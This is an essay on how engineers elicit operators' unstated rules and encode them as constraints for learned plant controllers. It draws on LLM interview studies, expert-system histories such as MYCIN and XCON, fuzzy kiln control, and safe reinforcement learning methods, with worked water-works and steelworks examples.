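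An interviewer can ask good follow-up questions and still learn little about how someone decides. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a model interview 46 adults for an hour each. The adults then answered 25 questions about moral and personal dilemmas. Predictions based on the interviews were not reliably better than predictions from a model that knew nothing about the person, or than choosing the majority answer. Follow-up questions adapted to the person led to no better predictions than fixed ones. Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews bring out people's traits rather than the policies they use to decide. The study asked lay people about questions of value, so the result may not apply to operators' decisions about equipment such as pumps, but it is consistent with the practice of asking operators about particular decisions instead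 of their general approach.

### Language models as analysts

In other studies, people conduct the interviews and give the transcripts to a model. *Comparison of Human and AI-Driven Interview Data Analysis in Industrial Work Context* (Tammela, Aromaa and Lammi, 2026) is the closest of these to plant work. Five workers lifted a load with a crane, guided by an AI assistant and by a remote expert who saw the job through smart glasses. Two researchers with over 20 years' experience analysed interviews with the workers, and ChatGPT 5 Pro analysed the same transcripts.

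The model and the human researchers reached largely the same main findings. The model emphasized safety more and identified a need for warnings that the load can sway or rotate, which the human analysis did not include. It also mistook a comment about the AI assistant for one about the smart glasses. The human researchers had been in the room and knew which device the worker meant. In a list of constraints, a similar mistake could attach a limit to the wrong pump. The comparison was small and qualitative, and the person who judged it had also developed the AI system.

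*Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025) had seven language models code think-aloud transcripts, and all of them agreed with human coders significantly less than the humans agreed with each other. *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (2025) found that raters generally preferred models' codes for easy sentences and people's codes for complex ones. An operator's most valuable remarks are likely to be the complex ones, with conditions and exceptions. Newer models may have narrowed these gaps, since the best-known model in the first study was Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

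A more ambitious approach skips the expert's explanation. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o a set of 320 conversations in which a pupil made a mistake in mathematics, each with a novice tutor's reply and an expert's. The model wrote a guide to how the experts decided what to say. Cho and colleagues compared the guide with a three-step framework that earlier researchers had developed from cognitive task analysis interviews with four expert tutors.

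Cho and colleagues then gave new tutors one guide or the other. On a ten-point scale, tutors with the model's guide came about half a point closer to the experts' scores than those with the interview-based framework. The improvement was mainly in how caring their replies were, with no significant difference in usefulness. GPT-4o also did the scoring, although the researchers checked its ratings against those of human tutors.

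The model was given a novice's reply alongside each expert's reply to the same mistake. An engineer at a plant would lack this advantage, because plant records rarely show what a novice would have done at the same moment. They would show that the water works operator started the smallest pump, but not that doing so avoided brown water.

*Investigating Knowledge Elicitation Automation with Large Language Models*, by van den Bent, Pernisch and Schlobach, does not support the finding Johnson cites it for, that AI-led interviews about transportation captured less than human-led ones. In that study, ChatGPT took the place of the expert and answered questions about a fantasy role-playing game. The researchers interviewed only two human experts for comparison, and the journal rejected the paper.

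Work in the operators' own industries is at an earlier stage. *Expert Mind* (2026) describes a system for preserving the knowledge of experts in the energy sector. It proposes a way to evaluate the system but reports no results. *KUPAS MASTER* (2026), a platform for recording practitioners' judgement in many fields, stores each piece of knowledge with the conditions under which it applies and the evidence for it, because an AI agent could otherwise apply a useful rule to the wrong case.

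In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) had Claude Opus 4.1 analyse how people might fail when a steam generator tube ruptures at a nuclear plant. Two specialists in the method reviewed the analysis, which showed substantial knowledge of the domain. The study included no operator interviews, but such a model could still save operators time. An engineer could have it list the likely limits at a plant, then use the interviews to correct the list and add what is missing. For the invented water works, the list might well include the fact that a sudden flow loosens rust in old iron pipes, which is general knowledge among water engineers. The operator would still have to say whether this happens in the pipe in question, and how long the pipe has to stand idle first.

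## Case histories and surveys of expert systems

Knowledge engineers adapted repertory grids, card sorts and laddering largely to collect knowledge for expert systems. Hospitals and companies began using these systems in the late 1970s and 1980s, so there is a record of what happened to elicited rules once people relied on them. Many of the systems disappointed their owners, and people have offered several explanations. Some concern the elicited knowledge and others concern the company that paid for it, so an engineer who wants constraints for a learned controller needs to distinguish between them.

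### Rules and the program that applies them

Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a small example called PUFF, which interpreted breathing tests at the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco. PUFF used 55 rules that engineers had worked out with a lung specialist. One of them, slightly simplified, was:

IF the airways are at least mildly obstructed,
and the passage of gas into the blood is at least mildly impaired,
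and total lung capacity is at least 110% of the predicted value,
and the share of air left after breathing out is at least 10 points above prediction,
THEN there is strong evidence (0.9) that the disease is emphysema.

The 0.9 is a certainty factor, a number for how strongly the conditions support the conclusion.

A separate program, the inference engine, selects which rules to apply. Feigenbaum's colleagues built PUFF by reusing the engine from MYCIN, a Stanford program that diagnosed infections and recommended antibiotics, and replacing MYCIN's rules about infections with the rules about lungs.

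MYCIN works backwards from a question. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) includes a consultation in which the program must identify the bacteria causing a patient's meningitis. One rule links certain bacteria to steroid treatment, so MYCIN must establish whether the patient takes steroids. A second rule excludes steroids if the patient's immune system is not suppressed, and a third excludes suppression if the patient is not a "compromised host" (someone with weakened resistance). The program therefore asks the doctor whether the patient is a compromised host. When the doctor answers no, it concludes that the patient's immune system is not suppressed and that the patient takes no steroids, so it drops the first rule.

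Much of the attraction of expert systems was that the rules were separate from the engine, so an engineer could in principle add or change a rule without reprogramming the rest.

### PUFF and the bottleneck

Feigenbaum's group had concluded that a program's power came mainly from its specialist knowledge, and only secondarily from its method of inference. If so, progress depends on how fast engineers can get that knowledge out of people, a step Feigenbaum called the bottleneck. He thought the expert was unable to share much of this knowledge: "He knows more than he is aware of knowing." But he also thought that a second person could uncover it by painstaking work on many specific problems.

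PUFF's engineers and a specialist went through 100 cases chosen to cover the range of lung diseases, wrote rules, and ran them on further cases. Wrong diagnoses that followed logically from the rules so far sometimes surprised or frustrated the specialist, and the two sides then repaired the rules. The specialist spent less than 50 hours, or under an hour per rule. The engineers spent less than 20 working weeks, or at most about 15 hours per rule. On 150 new cases, PUFF's diagnoses agreed with the specialist's roughly 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how closely the severity had to match.

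In this case, at least, an expert who could not have dictated the rules could correct them fairly quickly. But a program can score very well on such a test with its rarest rules missing, which matters for constraints. If a condition affects one patient in 200, the chance that 150 random patients include none with it is (1 − 1/200)¹⁵⁰, or 47%.

Calling elicitation a "bottleneck" can mean that it is slow or that it leaves things out. PUFF is evidence that elicitation need not be slow in a narrow field where every patient takes the same tests, but it provides little evidence about what elicitation leaves out. An editorial on the *problem of knowledge elicitation* later called the bottleneck claim an "early slogan" and said that people understood the practice of elicitation less well than any other area of applied AI.

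### A prohibition without its reason

One of MYCIN's rules closely resembled an operator's "we never do that". Clancey worded it as "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline."

MYCIN had a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. When Clancey tried to turn the program into a tutor for medical students, he found that it could repeat this rule but could not explain it. The drug binds to growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth. The people who wrote the rule had left out this reason because it is the same for every child, so a doctor doesn't need to think it through each time.

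Without the reason for the rule, nobody can tell when to break it. A doctor who knows that the harm is stained teeth would presumably give tetracycline to a child who would otherwise die. Since a large enough benefit would justify breaking it, the rule is a strong preference, although it reads like an absolute prohibition. Without the reason, nobody can check the age limit either. Clancey gave it as eight in 1983 but as seven in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), and nothing in either version would help a reader choose between them.

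Engineers who later ask an expert for the reason behind a rule may not get one. When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, they very often could not, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they normally took. Some stated reasons are wrong. Medical students learned to connect low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by thinking of bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have since discredited this explanation, but it still helps students remember a sound rule.

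MYCIN's certainty factors also hid information, because in rules about causes a single number reflected both how likely a disease was and how important it was to consider when choosing treatment. A rare but deadly infection could get the same number as a common, mild one. If an operator rates a risk "eight out of ten", an engineer should find out whether that refers to the chance of damage or its severity, since new equipment may change one without changing the other.

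No explanation can be complete, because each step rests on further steps. Explaining the tetracycline rule, for example, soon leads to the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey argues that an explanation only has to reach something its audience already understands. How much it must cover also depends on its purpose. In the invented water works where a sudden flow strips rust from the pipe, "it turns the water brown" is enough for deciding when to make an exception, but an engineer replacing the old iron pipe needs to know about the rust.

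Clancey also pointed out in 1993 that when a rule's conditions are spelled out, the program needs more data and no longer applies the rule in situations where it might have been relevant. If "start with the smallest pump" becomes "start with the smallest pump when the pipe has been quiet for six hours", the controller must receive the flow history. It also loses any protection the vaguer rule gave against other kinds of sudden flow.

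Clancey counts MYCIN as a success at its original job, and the missing reasons did not make it worse at that job. They caused trouble when people tried to use the rules for something else. Engineers who give a learned controller rules that operators wrote for one another are also using those rules for a new purpose.

### What it took to keep XCON correct

Digital Equipment Corporation let customers choose from thousands of parts when ordering a computer, and some orders left out essential parts or combined parts that would not work together. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built a rule-based program to check and complete the orders. He called it R1, and Digital called it XCON.

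Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) report in *Expert Systems* that XCON eventually configured over 97% of orders for the VAX-11 family, after three earlier attempts with conventional programming had failed. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* estimated the saving at $25 million a year.

XCON needed constant upkeep. It had about 750 rules when Digital received it in 1980. By 1987 it had 6,200, and about half of them changed every year, according to Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*. That is about 60 rules a week. Wright (1993) cites a similar estimate from Digital, that 40–50% of the product knowledge changed each year.

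Rules can also affect one another. A set of n rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so while the number of rules grew about eightfold, the number of pairs grew 68-fold, from 281,000 to 19.2 million. Most pairs never interact, but somebody has to know which ones do. Soloway and colleagues found that XCON performed satisfactorily but was increasingly difficult to change, and Digital developed a new rule language to write its successor.

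*R1 And Beyond*, Polit's account from inside Digital, reports that the company's engineers needed about a year and a great deal of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain XCON themselves. Digital later gave new maintainers a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

Some of this work made up for incomplete elicitation. Bobrow and colleagues break down 2,500 rules that Digital added to the original set:

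| Purpose of the added rules | Share |
|---|---|
| Major refinements of the knowledge | Somewhat under 40% |
| Minor refinements to improve the output | 10% |
| New types of computer | About 35% |
| New tasks, such as laying out cables | About 15% |

Roughly 1,200 rules, nearly half the additions, therefore refined what the program already did. If they all filled gaps in the prototype's knowledge of its original job, its 750 rules were fewer than 40% of what that job needed. The estimate is crude because rules differ in size and some refinements may have reorganised old knowledge. The rest of the additions would have been needed even if the first interviews had been perfect, because Digital kept introducing new computers and giving the program more to do.

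A plant changes more slowly than a computer catalogue. If a water works had 300 constraints and 5% of them needed attention each year, someone would have to revise 15, and noticing which 15 would be harder than revising them. Digital sorted reported problems into types, such as wrong knowledge, missing knowledge and wrong data about a part, and made a particular person responsible for each. This worked because mistakes came to light when, for example, a customer complained that a computer had arrived without a cable. A missing constraint in a plant would go unreported until a controller did something the operators would have avoided.

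### Just outside the scope

Bobrow and colleagues observe that the rules in systems like MYCIN often do not specify the limits of the knowledge they contain. A rule gives an answer whenever its conditions hold, even in circumstances its author never considered.

Some of MYCIN's rules contained assumptions that could fail without warning. One of Clancey's examples first checked that the patient was over 17 and an alcoholic. The age check kept the system from asking the doctor whether a small child was an alcoholic. But a sixteen-year-old who drank heavily would also fail the check, and the rule would ignore the drinking. Clancey remarks that the assumption that younger patients are not alcoholics was not true by definition, and that it should have had a certainty factor.

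An operator's rule can contain the same kind of shortcut. "Check the pump's temperature after an hour" may work only if the pump runs at one speed, as it always did until a learned controller began to vary the speed. Plant staff have little reason to mention conditions that have never changed, even though a new controller may well change them.

Pride, an expert system that helped Xerox engineers design the rollers that carry paper through a copier, stored each constraint with the conditions under which it applied. One constraint required the idler roller to be at least 1.2 times as wide as the roller that drives it. Its entry recorded that the constraint was mandatory, that it applied only to idlers wider than 50 millimetres, and that a design that failed it could be fixed by trying a wider idler or a narrower driver. When that advice did not work, the program prompted the engineer for input.

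Pride's developers assumed that some knowledge would always be missing, so they built an assistant and left the engineer in charge. In one test, the assistant found flaws in an engineer's design and proposed another that avoided them. A constraint elicited for a plant could usefully have the same entries, with the reason added.

### Systems that worked and were abandoned

The best-known evidence on how expert systems fared comes from Gill's *Early Expert-Systems* (1995). Gill took a 1987 catalogue of commercial expert systems, traced an important subset by telephone, and collected details on each. Most had fallen into disuse by 1992, but about a third were still thriving.

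Gill found that the short lives of many systems did not come from missing their technical or economic targets. The most significant causes appeared to be:

- users who did not accept the system
- developers who left
- trouble handing the system over from development to maintenance
- changes in the organisation's priorities

Other evidence also suggests that people and management mattered. *Exploring the factors associated with expert systems success* (Yoon, Guimaraes and O'Neal, 1995) used data that IBM had collected from 69 project managers. User satisfaction rose with the quality of the developers and their tools and with users' involvement in the work, and it also depended on the users' characteristics. Even XCON was nearly cancelled three times. Bobrow and colleagues blame the word "expert", because it led people at Digital to expect no mistakes from a prototype that was still making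 them.

*A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* is much more positive, citing published records of 440 systems in use and tasks cut from days to hours or minutes. But companies are more likely to write about a system that works, and few write again when they stop using it, so Gill's follow-up is better evidence of how long systems lasted.

J. Cullen and A. Bryman surveyed expert system projects and asked, in the title of their 1988 article, whether it was time to reassess the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Their survey is a reason to doubt that getting knowledge from experts was usually what held builders back.

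Together, these surveys weaken the case for blaming elicitation, but less than they might seem to. Gill followed up systems that were already in a commercial catalogue, so the survey probably missed projects that failed earlier because their experts could not explain themselves. Two of Gill's managerial causes also involve knowledge. When a developer leaves, the unrecorded reasons for the rules are lost, and the people who take over maintenance need those reasons.

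Builders' reports show how hard elicitation felt, but not how much knowledge it missed. In the experiment with transcripts about lung diseases, experienced knowledge engineers missed more than half of the knowledge in the transcripts, and somebody on an ordinary project could miss as much without finding the work difficult. Meeting technical targets does not show that the knowledge is complete either. People set targets for the cases they have in mind, so a program could meet all of them and still lack every prohibition that nobody mentioned.

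The surveys suggest that a plant that elicits good constraints but has nobody to maintain them will probably lose the benefit within a few years.

### Kiln operators' rules

The success closest to plant control was in cement making. A cement kiln is a long, sloping, rotating cylinder in which a flame turns ground rock into lumps called clinker. The operator mainly adjusts the fuel and a fan that draws gas through the kiln.

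Engineers first tried to automate kiln control with mathematical models of the kiln. The results were disappointing and never reached the market, according to the patent *Method of controlling a rotary kiln during start-up*. In the mid-1970s the Danish company F. L. Smidth instead wrote down kiln operators' experience as verbal rules that a computer could apply, an approach L. P. Holmblad and J.-J. Østergaard described in 1982.

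Jantzen (1998), in *Fuzzy Supervisory Control*, traces the idea to two sources. One was an experiment by Mamdani and Assilian in controlling a steam engine with rules. The other was a 1972 textbook for kiln operators by Peray and Waddell, with a numbered list of situations. These are four of them, all with the burning zone, the hottest part of the kiln, at the right temperature:

| Oxygen in the gas | Back-end temperature | What to do | Why |
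|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Speed up the fan and add fuel | The fan raises the oxygen and the back-end temperature, and the fuel keeps the burning zone hot |
| Low | OK | Reduce fuel slightly | To raise the oxygen |
| Low | High | Reduce fuel and slow the fan | Less fuel raises the oxygen, and the slower fan cools the back end and keeps the burning zone steady |
| OK | OK | Nothing, but keep watching | |

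The table prescribes more fuel for low oxygen in one row and less in the next two, so a single rule about oxygen would have been wrong. It also has a column of reasons, which MYCIN lacked, so someone who fits a different fan can work out which rules need to change.

### How "slightly" became a number

A conventional program would need a cut-off for "low" oxygen. With a cut-off of 1.5%, a reading of 1.49% would trigger the full response and 1.51% would trigger none. Holmblad and Østergaard used fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. A membership function converts each reading into a degree. With invented numbers, the function for "low" oxygen at x per cent might be:

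- low(x) = 1 when x is 1 or less
- low(x) = 2 − x when x is between 1 and 2
- low(x) = 0 when x is 2 or more

Over this range, let the degree of "OK" be 1 − low(x). A reading of 1.3% is then low to degree 0.7 and OK to degree 0.3.

Suppose both temperatures are fully OK. The rule "reduce fuel slightly" applies to degree 0.7, and the rule "do nothing" to degree 0.3. If an engineer has set "slightly" at 2%, one common way to combine rules is a weighted average:

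change in fuel = Σ wᵢuᵢ / Σ wᵢ = (0.7 × −2% + 0.3 × 0%) / (0.7 + 0.3) = −1.4%

Here wᵢ is the degree to which rule i applies and uᵢ is the change it specifies. As the oxygen falls from 2% to 1%, the cut in fuel grows smoothly from 0 to 2%.

This lets operators keep their own words, but somebody still has to choose the 1%, the 2% and the size of "slightly". If shifts disagree about what "low" means, the engineer has to pick one meaning or average them.

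Averaging rules also fails when one of them is a prohibition. Suppose one rule calls for 2% more fuel and another forbids any increase, and both apply to degree 0.5. The average is a 1% increase, which breaks the prohibition. Kiln engineers have therefore handled limits separately. *Intelligent control system of an industrial lime kiln process* (Järvensivu, Saari and Jämsä-Jounela, 2001) describes a system at a Finnish pulp mill in which a separate module takes over when temperature, pressure or sulphur emissions exceed a preset limit. The system also checks that every new setpoint is within an acceptable range.

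Operators' goals also conflict, and F. L. Smidth's program pursues them in order of importance. For a kiln, the goals might be stable running, good clinker, high output, complete combustion and low fuel use. The furnace operators at Bainbridge's steelworks similarly had an order for cutting power.

### What the kilns reported

F. L. Smidth ran its first experiments at a cement plant in 1978, and a Swedish pulp mill installed a fuzzy controller on a lime kiln the following year. Skjøth (1984) reported that fuzzy control of a kiln producing 1,500 tons a day at the Oregon Portland Cement Company reduced fluctuations and made decisions more consistent across operators. In 2001, Järvensivu and colleagues wrote that fuzzy and rule-based systems had proved successful on industrial kilns. The Finnish mill had begun its own work in 1993 with a fuzzy controller based on interviews with operators, and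 the promising results encouraged the mill to continue.

Much of this evidence comes from people who built, sold or ran the systems, and a before-and-after comparison can include the effects of other improvements made at the same time. Still, companies kept installing such controllers for over twenty years, which is hard to explain if the controllers did not work.

Steadier control also makes the limits matter more. In Jantzen's example of a waste incinerator, too high a temperature makes material build up on the walls, and severe build-up forces a shutdown for cleaning. Holding the temperature steadier lets the plant run closer to the maximum and burn more waste. But the safety margin kept under the old, unsteady operation may also have protected against something nobody wrote down.

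### Five advisers and one kiln's log

A British journal article, *A comparison of expert system and human operator performance for cement kiln* (1990), tested elicited rules against operators' behaviour. The researchers combined an observational study of a kiln with Peray and Waddell's published rules, and wrote five versions of an advisory program. They ran each version on data logged from the kiln and used statistical tests to find which came closest to the operators' actions. They also learned from the comparison which techniques the operators used in practice.

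An engineer with a list of elicited rules and a plant log could compare the two. If operators regularly depart from a rule they gave in an interview, either the rule has an exception or the operators do not follow it in practice.

The choice of score needs care. Suppose operators act in 10 of the 60 minutes in an hour, about as often as Bainbridge's furnace operators. A program that always advises doing nothing agrees with them 83% of the time. One remedy is Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement pₒ with the agreement pₑ that would arise by chance:

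κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

For the program that never acts, both figures are 83% and κ is 0.

A program can also agree with operators without controlling the process well. For example, one that copied the furnace operators' unnecessary power cuts would score well on agreement. And since the kiln's data was recorded while people were in charge, the programs never had to respond to conditions that their own advice had produced.

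### Why kilns were easier

The kiln engineers had far less knowledge to elicit than XCON's builders. Three readings with three grades each make 27 combinations, few enough for a textbook to list, while even XCON's prototype drew on a database of about 4,000 parts. The physics of a kiln also stays much the same from year to year, although its bricks wear and its raw materials vary.

A kiln responds slowly, so an operator has time to notice a poor decision and reverse it. Engineers also find out fairly soon whether a rule is bad, because instruments measure temperature and oxygen continuously. Harm to quality takes longer to detect. At the Finnish mill, staff sampled the burnt lime every eight hours and the laboratory took about two more to analyze it, so a rule that slightly harmed quality could go unnoticed for most of a day.

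In the usual arrangement, the program adjusted the same setpoints as an operator in the control room, who chose between manual and automatic control. Jantzen notes that this choice can create conflicts, but it also meant that the rules did not have to cover everything. When something happened outside their scope, the operator could take over and use knowledge that nobody had elicited. Good results from such a kiln show that the rules and the operator were sufficient together.

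These explanations were all offered after the fact, and nobody has tested them by varying one factor at a time. Peray and Waddell had also already put many of the rules in a book, so F. L. Smidth's engineers began with knowledge that was no longer tacit. Jantzen's own design method assumes that someone has already acquired the operators' knowledge. The kilns are therefore good evidence that a computer can run a plant on operators' stated rules, but weaker evidence that interviews recover the unstated ones. The Finnish interviews are more direct evidence about unstated rules, but they produced rules for running the kiln, and nobody reported how many of the operators' prohibitions they had captured.

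### Adding exceptions case by case

While maintaining a medical expert system that interpreted thyroid tests, Paul Compton and colleagues in Sydney noticed that experts rarely explain how they reached a conclusion. Instead, they justify it, and the justification depends on which alternatives they are arguing against. An expert who has to state a complete rule in advance has no particular alternative in mind. In the late 1980s, Compton responded with a method called ripple-down rules, which starts with a simple rule and adds an exception whenever the expert rejects a result.

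Suppose the first rule at the invented water works is to start the largest pump when the tanks need refilling. When the operator rejects that advice in a later case, the program displays the differences between the new case and the one that led to the rule, and the operator picks the difference that matters. The program stores the answer as an exception, together with the new case.

| Rule | Case that prompted it |
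|---|---|
| If the tanks need refilling, start the largest pump | Level 3.6 metres; another large pump had run all evening |
| Exception: if the pipe has been quiet for six hours, start the smallest | Level 3.4 metres; pipe quiet all night |
| Exception to that exception: if the level is below 3 metres, start the largest | Level 2.5 metres; pipe quiet all night |

Each exception takes effect only where the rule above it would have applied, so the operator can add one without checking it against thousands of others, which avoids much of XCON's difficulty. The stored cases also preserve some of what was lost in MYCIN, because a later engineer can see what the operator was looking at, although the operator's reason for the exception still needs recording. The expert can also do the work without a knowledge engineer. In a system that Edwards, Compton and colleagues described in 1993, a pathologist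 maintained the rules for interpreting laboratory reports.

With this method, the same knowledge may have to be entered in several branches, and a badly chosen early rule can collect many exceptions. A more serious drawback for constraints is that the operator adds an exception only after seeing a wrong answer. In a laboratory, the pathologist can correct a report before it goes out, but if a controller is already running the pumps, a wrong answer could send brown water to a town.

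Engineers should therefore collect exceptions in a simulator or while the controller only gives advice. They also need to know when to stop, and a long run without corrections is weaker evidence than people may expect. If operators have accepted n pieces of advice in a row, the highest error rate p reasonably consistent with that record satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n. After 300 acceptances, the controller could still be wrong 1% of the time, which at ten decisions an hour is more than two wrong decisions a day. This calculation also assumes that future situations will resemble those 300.

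## From an operator's statement to a constraint a machine can enforce

Before a program can enforce an exception that an operator has described, someone has to turn the operator's words into a test on numbers the program receives. "Bring the flow up gently," for example, doesn't specify which flow, how gently, or whether the advice still holds in an emergency. The engineer has to settle these questions, and the answers determine what kind of constraint to write.

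### Five forms of limit

Most limits that operators mention take one of five forms. The examples below come from the invented water works, except the steelworks' power allowance.

| Form | What an operator might say | What a program can check |
|---|---|---|
| Bound | "The tanks never go below 3 metres." | Level ≥ 3 at every minute |
| Rate limit | "Bring the flow up gently or you'll strip the pipe." | Flow now − flow a minute ago ≤ r |
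| Budget over time | "We get fifty megawatts for the half-hour." | (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₃₀) / 30 ≤ 50 |
| Waiting or ordering rule | "Once that pump stops, leave it an hour." | At each start, minutes since the last stop ≥ 60 |
| Prohibition in a given context | "Not that pump, not with the valve half shut." | If the valve is 40–60% open, the pump is off |

The operator probably can't supply the r in the second row, so the engineer has to find it by experiment. The engineer also has to test the 40% and 60% in the last row, because the operator said only "half shut".

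Power grids have the same kinds of limits. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of control tasks designed with grid operators and built on the French operator RTE's simulator. Each line has a maximum capacity, each generator has a limit on how fast its output can change, and a line that has just disconnected has to stay off for several steps. Marchesini and colleagues note a debate about how often operators can safely switch each component without wearing it out, so that limit has no settled value.

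Some of these tests require information about the past. The current tank level doesn't show when a pump last stopped, so the engineer has to add a timer to the controller's inputs. In the grid tasks, the state includes the remaining waiting time for each line. A budget requires a running total as well as a timer.

An engineer often can't tell what form a constraint should take from the operator's words alone. An operator at the steelworks could say "we can't go over fifty", and an engineer who had not watched the job would write down a bound.

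### The furnace allowance, minute by minute

The steelworks that Bainbridge studied could use an average of 50 MW over each half-hour. Suppose the furnaces draw 60 MW for 10 minutes, and then one of them finishes a stage and the total falls to 45 MW for the other 20. The average is

(60 × 10 + 45 × 20) / 30 = 50 MW

which is exactly the allowance. A cap of 50 MW at every instant forbids the first 10 minutes, and so forbids what the experienced operators did. It also wastes power. If the furnaces can still use only 45 MW in the last 20 minutes, the capped half-hour averages 46.7 MW, and the works loses almost 7% of the electricity it could have used.

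The correct constraint is harder to enforce because nobody can check it until the half-hour is over, when it is too late to prevent a breach. The program therefore has to check every minute whether the works could still cut its power enough to stay within the limit.

The operators also had a rule that the electricity contract did not contain, against cutting power at stages where the steel would suffer. To see what this does to the allowance, suppose the 60 MW consists of three parts:

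- 20 MW goes to furnaces that can safely go without it.
- 15 MW goes to furnace C, which should finish its stage at minute 10 and must not lose power before then.
- 25 MW goes to furnaces that must keep their power for the whole half-hour.

Bainbridge notes that operators could predict the end of some stages better than others, so furnace C might run late. In the worst case it runs to the end of the half-hour, and the lowest the works can go is 40 MW. If the controller stays at 60 MW until minute t and then makes every safe cut, it keeps within the allowance as long as

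60t + 40(30 − t) ≤ 1,500

which gives t ≤ 15. The controller can therefore wait until minute 15 to see whether furnace C finishes. If C finishes at minute 14, the controller needs to cut the 20 MW for only three minutes.

If nobody had told the engineer that C must keep its power, the program would count C's 15 MW as available for cutting, put the lowest possible usage at 25 MW, and calculate 60t + 25(30 − t) ≤ 1,500, or t ≤ 21.4. It would wait until minute 21, when the safe cuts would no longer be enough. To meet the electricity limit, the only one in its list, it would then have to take power from C and spoil the steel. The unwritten rule about quality therefore affects how early the controller must start cutting power to stay within the electricity limit.

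### Limits on average cost

Researchers who train controllers to respect limits mostly use the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a reinforcement learning problem in which what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The constrained version adds one or more costs, numbers that count how badly or how often the controller breaks a limit. The aim is to find the policy that

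maximises E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

while keeping E[Σ γᵗ cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ dᵢ for each limit i

The reward r and the weight γ work as in ordinary reinforcement learning. E is the expected value, cᵢ is the cost for limit i, and dᵢ is the most of it the designers will accept. For the water tanks, the cost could be 1 for every minute the level is below 3 metres and 0 otherwise.

As Marchesini and colleagues explain, the usual training method turns this back into an ordinary problem by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

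expected reward − Σ λᵢ (expected costᵢ − dᵢ)

The program adjusts each weight λᵢ as it trains. If the controller exceeds limit i, λᵢ rises and breaches are penalised more heavily. If the controller stays within the limit by some margin, λᵢ falls towards zero. In the ideal case the weight settles at the limit's shadow price, so the designers don't have to guess a penalty beforehand.

The method needs no equations for the plant, but it does need a great many trials, so it requires a simulator or a plant where mistakes do little harm. Its guarantee applies to averages. If we ignore γ, a controller that keeps the tanks full for 99 days and leaves them too low for 100 minutes on the hundredth averages one low minute a day, which is acceptable if d is one minute.

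Designers can set d to zero. Since this cost is never negative, its average is zero only if the controller never breaks the limit. But training can only estimate the average from the days it has simulated. After 1,000 simulated days without a breach, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, or roughly one day a year.

In the furnace example, the electricity board limits the average within each half-hour, whereas a constraint on expected energy limits the average across many half-hours. A controller could use 27 MWh in one half-hour and 23 MWh in the next and still satisfy an expected-energy limit of 25 MWh, but the works would pay a penalty for the first. To match the contract, the cost has to be 1 for each half-hour that goes over the limit, with d at or near zero.

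Marchesini and colleagues point out that limits that must hold at every moment describe power grid safety better than limits on a total, which are often easier to fit into existing training methods. When a limit applies to a total, an engineer should therefore check whether the operator meant it that way or whether that form was chosen because it was easier to train with.

### Blocking actions before they take effect

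A safety filter works on each decision separately. Khandelwal, Yip and Sheth, in *Toward Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning via Editable Specifications*, write the permitted set in state s as

A(s) = {a : C(s, a) = 0}

where C(s, a) is 1 if some constraint forbids action a in state s, and 0 if none does. The filter sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero and scales up the rest. Suppose that after a quiet night the controller would start the largest pump with probability 0.6, the smallest with probability 0.3, and none with probability 0.1. A constraint forbids the largest. The filter divides the remaining probabilities by 0.4, so the controller starts the smallest pump with probability 0.75 and none with probability 0.25.

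Filtering out forbidden actions gives a much stronger guarantee than limiting them on average, because the controller never takes one, even on its first day and however badly it has trained. For many operators' rules, the filter also needs no model of the plant. For example, it can check whether the pump may run by reading only the valve position.

A limit on an action's consequences is harder to enforce. Whether starting a pump will keep the tanks above 3 metres depends on demand over the next few hours, so the filter needs a predictive model. It also has to look more than one step ahead. Suppose the level is 3.05 metres, a main has burst, and water is leaving faster than the largest pump can replace it. Every action now leads to a level below 3 metres, so the filter has no action it can permit. The controller made the mistake hours earlier, when it let the level get so low.

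### Slowing down near the edge

A control barrier function prevents many of these dead ends by restricting the controller more as it gets closer to a limit. The engineer chooses a function h that is zero at the limit and positive on the safe side. For the tanks, h can be the level minus 3 metres. The filter then permits only actions for which

h(next) ≥ (1 − α) × h(now)

where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.2 and hourly steps, the controller may use up at most a fifth of the remaining margin in any hour.

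At the real water works that Donâncio and colleagues described, each metre of level is 1,600 cubic metres of water. The rule gives these limits:

| Level | Margin h | Largest permitted fall in an hour | Largest net outflow in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 metres | 2 metres | 0.4 metres | 640 cubic metres |
| 4 metres | 1 metre | 0.2 metres | 320 cubic metres |
| 3.5 metres | 0.5 metres | 0.1 metres | 160 cubic metres |
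| 3 metres | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After n hours the margin is at least (1 − α)ⁿ times what it was at the start, which can get very small but never negative. The tanks therefore stay above 3 metres at every hourly check, on two conditions. The first is that the model predicts the next level correctly:

next level = level + (water pumped in − water used) / 1,600

If the demand forecast can be too low by 80 cubic metres an hour, the filter has to keep an extra margin of 0.05 metres. The filter also assumes that some available action always satisfies the rule. If demand can exceed what the pumps deliver by 400 cubic metres an hour, the rule already fails at 4 metres. The engineer then has to choose a different h that counts a level as safe only if the pumps can hold it through the worst likely demand.

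Operators can help choose α and h even if they have never heard of either. An engineer can ask them how long they could wait, at several different levels, before they had to start a pump. Their answers trace the line the function needs to follow.

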